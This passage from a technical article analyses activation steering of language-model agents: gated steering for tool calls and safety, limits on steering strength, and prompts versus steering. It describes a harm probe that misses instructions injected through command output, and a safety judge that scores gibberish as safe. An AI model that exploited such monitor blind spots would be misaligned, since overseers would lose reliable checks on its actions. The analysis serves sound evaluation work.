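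*The Format Tax* attributes most of the lost accuracy to the instruction to use a format, and little to the constraint. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, instead attributes the loss to the decoder. The averages in *The Format Tax* hide some large effects of the constraint. On maths problems in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points with the instruction alone and 11.0 with the constraint added. One closed model, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on maths under an XML constraint because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. The most helpful measure was to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second pass, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

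A constraint can also push a model into calling a tool when it shouldn't. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Half the requests needed one of ten listed tools, and for the other half the right answer was "None". The constraint allowed only the ten names and "None". It improved tool choice for every model in both languages. But compared with free generation, it clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. No combination showed a clear increase.

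Lee also describes how a JSON schema that covers the whole output can stop the model from making any tool calls, by forbidding the bracket that opens a Qwen-style tool-call tag. Applying the schema only after the opening tag avoids this, but it can't restore a call that steering has already prevented.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering multiplies the steering strength by a gate $g$, much as masking multiplies it by $m_t$, but a detector sets $g$ from the model's activations. In the simplest version, a probe uses the activation to estimate how likely the input is to need steering, and $g$ is 1 if the estimate is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several such methods, most of them built to make models refuse harmful requests. CAST uses activation patterns to decide whether to steer, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength.

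If the gate has stayed at 0 from the start of a conversation, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without the vector, so the damage to ordinary work depends on false alarms. If the detector fires on 5% of harmless steps and steering ruins 30% of the steps it touches, steering ruins 1.5% of harmless steps. A task of 20 such steps then fails 26% of the time if the agent can't recover. Without the gate, almost every such task would fail.

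#### ASA

The ASA method of Wang and colleagues steers tool use itself, not tone. It makes one edit per request, at the last prompt token. A small classifier first decides whether the request concerns maths, code, search or translation, and the method combines a vector for that domain with a general tool-use vector. A probe then estimates the probability $p$ that the request needs a tool, which sets the gate:

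$$g = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p > \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p < 1-\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, for example, the method steers the model toward a tool call when $p$ is above 0.6 and away from one when $p$ is below 0.4, and it does not steer in between. The gate therefore determines the direction of steering as well as whether to steer.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where F1 scores the decision to call a tool.

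| | Needed calls made | Needless calls | F1 | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.5% | 14.6% | 0.18 | 100% |
| Prompt with examples | 20.8% | 27.1% | 0.28 | 82% |
| Steering without the gate | 36.5% | 50.0% | 0.39 | Not reported |
| ASA | 35.4% | 5.2% | 0.50 | 88% |

The gate removed about nine in ten of the needless tool calls that ungated steering caused and hardly changed the number of needed calls. ASA still missed nearly two thirds of the needed calls. The rates are consistent with a test of 96 prompts that needed a call and 96 that didn't, which would mean ASA raised needed calls from 11 to 34 and cut needless calls from 14 to 5. The drop in needless calls is weaker evidence than the rise in needed ones.

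Wang and colleagues checked each call for readable JSON, a permitted tool name and usable arguments. Their figures show a decline in validity, although they describe it as stable. The share of calls with a valid format fell from 100% to 88% (or to 94.9%, the paper's other figure for the same setting), the share with valid arguments from 99% to 87%, and the share with a permitted tool name from 96% to 74%. Steering may have damaged the calls, or the extra calls may have come on requests that were harder for the model. Even so, needed calls with a valid format and tool name appear to have risen from 10 to 27 out of 96.

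#### Agent MechSuits

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a gate to agents that run commands on a computer. They tested agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Before each action, a probe reads the activation at the last token and classifies the step as harmful or not. If the probe classifies it as harmful, the method changes the ten numbers, out of thousands in the activation, that most affect the probe's output. It adds the same amount to each of them, at one layer and at every input token.

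The method also searches for a strength at each flagged step. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, proposes a strength, the agent generates an action with it, and DeepSeek scores the action from 0 to 10 for safety ($s$) and utility ($u$). The search keeps the action with the highest value of

$$J = 0.6\,s + 0.4\,u$$

The search took about eight rounds per flagged step on average, and each round needed one generation by the agent and one judgment by DeepSeek. The probe added less than a second. For a shop that wants quick replies, the search would be the slow part, and a developer who already uses such a judge could have it block the harmful action instead.

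With steering, an average of 13% of harmful steps remained harmful across five random seeds, compared with 86% without it. But the share of outputs that got stuck repeating themselves or stopped mid-sentence rose from about 2% to 19%. These two changes overlap because the safety judge's instructions count any output without a concretely dangerous action as safe, including gibberish. In the main run on Llama, harmful steps fell by 57 percentage points while broken outputs rose by 26, so broken outputs could account for nearly half of the improvement. Steering in random directions also reduced harm in the two models where the researchers tried it, though by less.

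On Llama, a gentler edit that steered only the last token did nearly as well as the full method. It left 26.2% of the steps harmful, compared with 16.7%, and collapsed outputs stayed at the unsteered rate of 2.4%.

The agents did much better on harmless tasks. Luo and colleagues reran the tasks that each agent had solved without the method. With the method on, the Llama agent still solved 95.7% of them, the Gemma agent 93.2% and the Qwen agent 91.3%. This end-to-end test is useful because it includes both false alarms and the damage they cause. But the researchers left out the tasks that each agent had failed without the method, so the test can't show whether the method helped an agent solve any of those.

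A detector can also fail without any visible sign. The probe didn't reliably detect harmful instructions when they were hidden in a command's output instead of the user's request. When the researchers switched the steering vector on by hand, it still cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

#### Finer gates, and the shop

A gate can also apply to individual numbers in the activation instead of a whole step. At each generation step, *GAPS* changes a number only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted concept. It reduced Gemma-3's toxic output from 6.52% to 0.48%, with the same loss of general ability as the method it was compared with. The test used ordinary text, not tool calls.

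The obvious detector for the shop, which would apply the warmth vector only to upset customers, would protect routine questions about delivery times but not refund calls. The upset customers are the ones with cracked kettles, so the vector would be active in the conversations that lead to refunds, and those calls would still need masking by span.

### Setting a limit before choosing the strength

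Write $B(\alpha)$ for how much a vector changes the target behaviour, and $C(\alpha)$ for the agent's score on a test of capability. A developer who will accept a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ chooses

$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\max_{\alpha} B(\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(0) - C(\alpha) \le \varepsilon$$

PRISM, for example, rejected any steering strength that lowered BFCL accuracy by more than 5 points. Fixing the limit $\varepsilon$ in advance stops a developer from choosing the strength with the warmest replies and then explaining away the broken tool calls. It also stops a large gain on one measure from justifying a loss of any size on another.

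The weighted score in *Agent MechSuits* doesn't require a minimum utility score. An action that scores 10 for safety and 0 for utility gets 6.0, which beats the 5.8 of an action that scores 7 for safety and 4 for utility. A minimum would have ruled out the first action, however safe it was.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a more cautious rule. When a classifier recognises a relevant input, the system tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest that meets two conditions, one on how much the response changes and one on probability mass. This leaves some room for error, whereas maximising $B$ tends to push the strength to the limit.

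A limit on lost calls is less reliable when the validation set is small. With 86 calls, the number PRISM used, a limit of 5 percentage points allows four lost calls. A vector that breaks 7% of calls and repairs none should fail, but it would pass about 27% of the time by luck. With 500 calls and the same limit, it would pass about 4% of the time. Trying several strengths makes a lucky pass more likely because each one is another chance to pass.

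Rare failures are harder still to catch. If a vector breaks one call in 50, a set of 86 calls has an 18% chance of containing no broken calls. An agent that makes thousands of calls a day would make a broken one within an hour. The set may also contain no examples of some kinds of failure, such as needless refunds or ignored tool results.

These sets can be small. The percentages that *Agent MechSuits* reports for harmful steps are consistent with totals of about 42 steps for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. With 14 steps, one changed outcome moves the rate by 7 points, so a 5-point limit would allow no lost steps, or one if the developer rounded generously.

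The limit also has to apply to the right measure. Wang and colleagues chose ASA's strength by F1 on validation data, with no limit on lost validity. Their test results at five strengths show what a limit would have done:

| Strength | F1 | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 88% |

At a strength of 4, the model made far more successful calls than before, but a 5-point limit on the drop in format validity would have allowed only a strength of 0.5 and lost nearly all of that benefit. When a vector changes how often an agent calls tools, it makes more sense to limit the drop in completed tasks than the drop in call validity. A developer could reasonably limit both for a tone vector, which shouldn't change the number of calls.

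### Using a prompt instead

The simplest way to make the shop's agent warmer is to tell it to be warm. *Mind the Performance Gap* compared this approach with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that quality, and finds sparse-autoencoder features that separate them. It then sets those features to new values as the model runs.

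The researchers tried 14 styles on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering, and a judging model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for style and coherence.

| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | No style requested | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama-8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% |
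| Llama-8B | Steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama-8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama-70B | No style requested | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama-70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama-70B | Steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama-70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Prompting preserved accuracy. With steering, accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting in the smaller model and 13 points lower in the larger one. Some of that gap probably comes from formatting errors, because the models had to put their answer in a tag and a response without a valid tag counted as wrong. This format requirement makes the result more relevant to tool calls than knowledge test results usually are, although the study included no tools.

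The accuracy scores overstate prompting's advantage over steering, because prompting had little effect on style. It raised the style score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one, while steering raised it by about half a point in both. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same change in style, but the study used Auto Steer only at its default strength. A weaker setting might have matched the prompt's small effect with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The results are therefore good evidence against using Auto Steer at its default strength, but weaker evidence against steering in general.

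Prompts also have side effects. An instruction stays in the context while the agent writes its calls, and *The Format Tax* found that just asking for a format lowered accuracy. A prompt for warmth therefore needs the same tool tests as a warmth vector. A prompt is still the better place to start, because it requires no access to the model's activations and the developer can read and edit it. In RealControlBench, a written instruction also beat every vector at completing a request after the user's second message.

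The case for steering is stronger where prompting has been tried and doesn't work. Adding examples to the prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly doubled the needed tool calls but also nearly doubled the needless ones, while steering with ASA increased needed calls and reduced needless ones. When Luo and colleagues used the prompt to remind their agents to act safely, 48% to 83% of the harmful steps remained harmful, depending on the model. Their steering method reduced this to 4% to 17%, but it also produced more broken output. Both comparisons involve small open models and vectors for tool use or safety.

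A tone vector would need to pass a similar comparison. The shop could write its best prompt, measure how warm the replies are, and look for the lowest steering strength that makes them warmer while refunds keep working. If customers can't tell the replies with the vector from those without it, the vector adds risk without a noticeable benefit.
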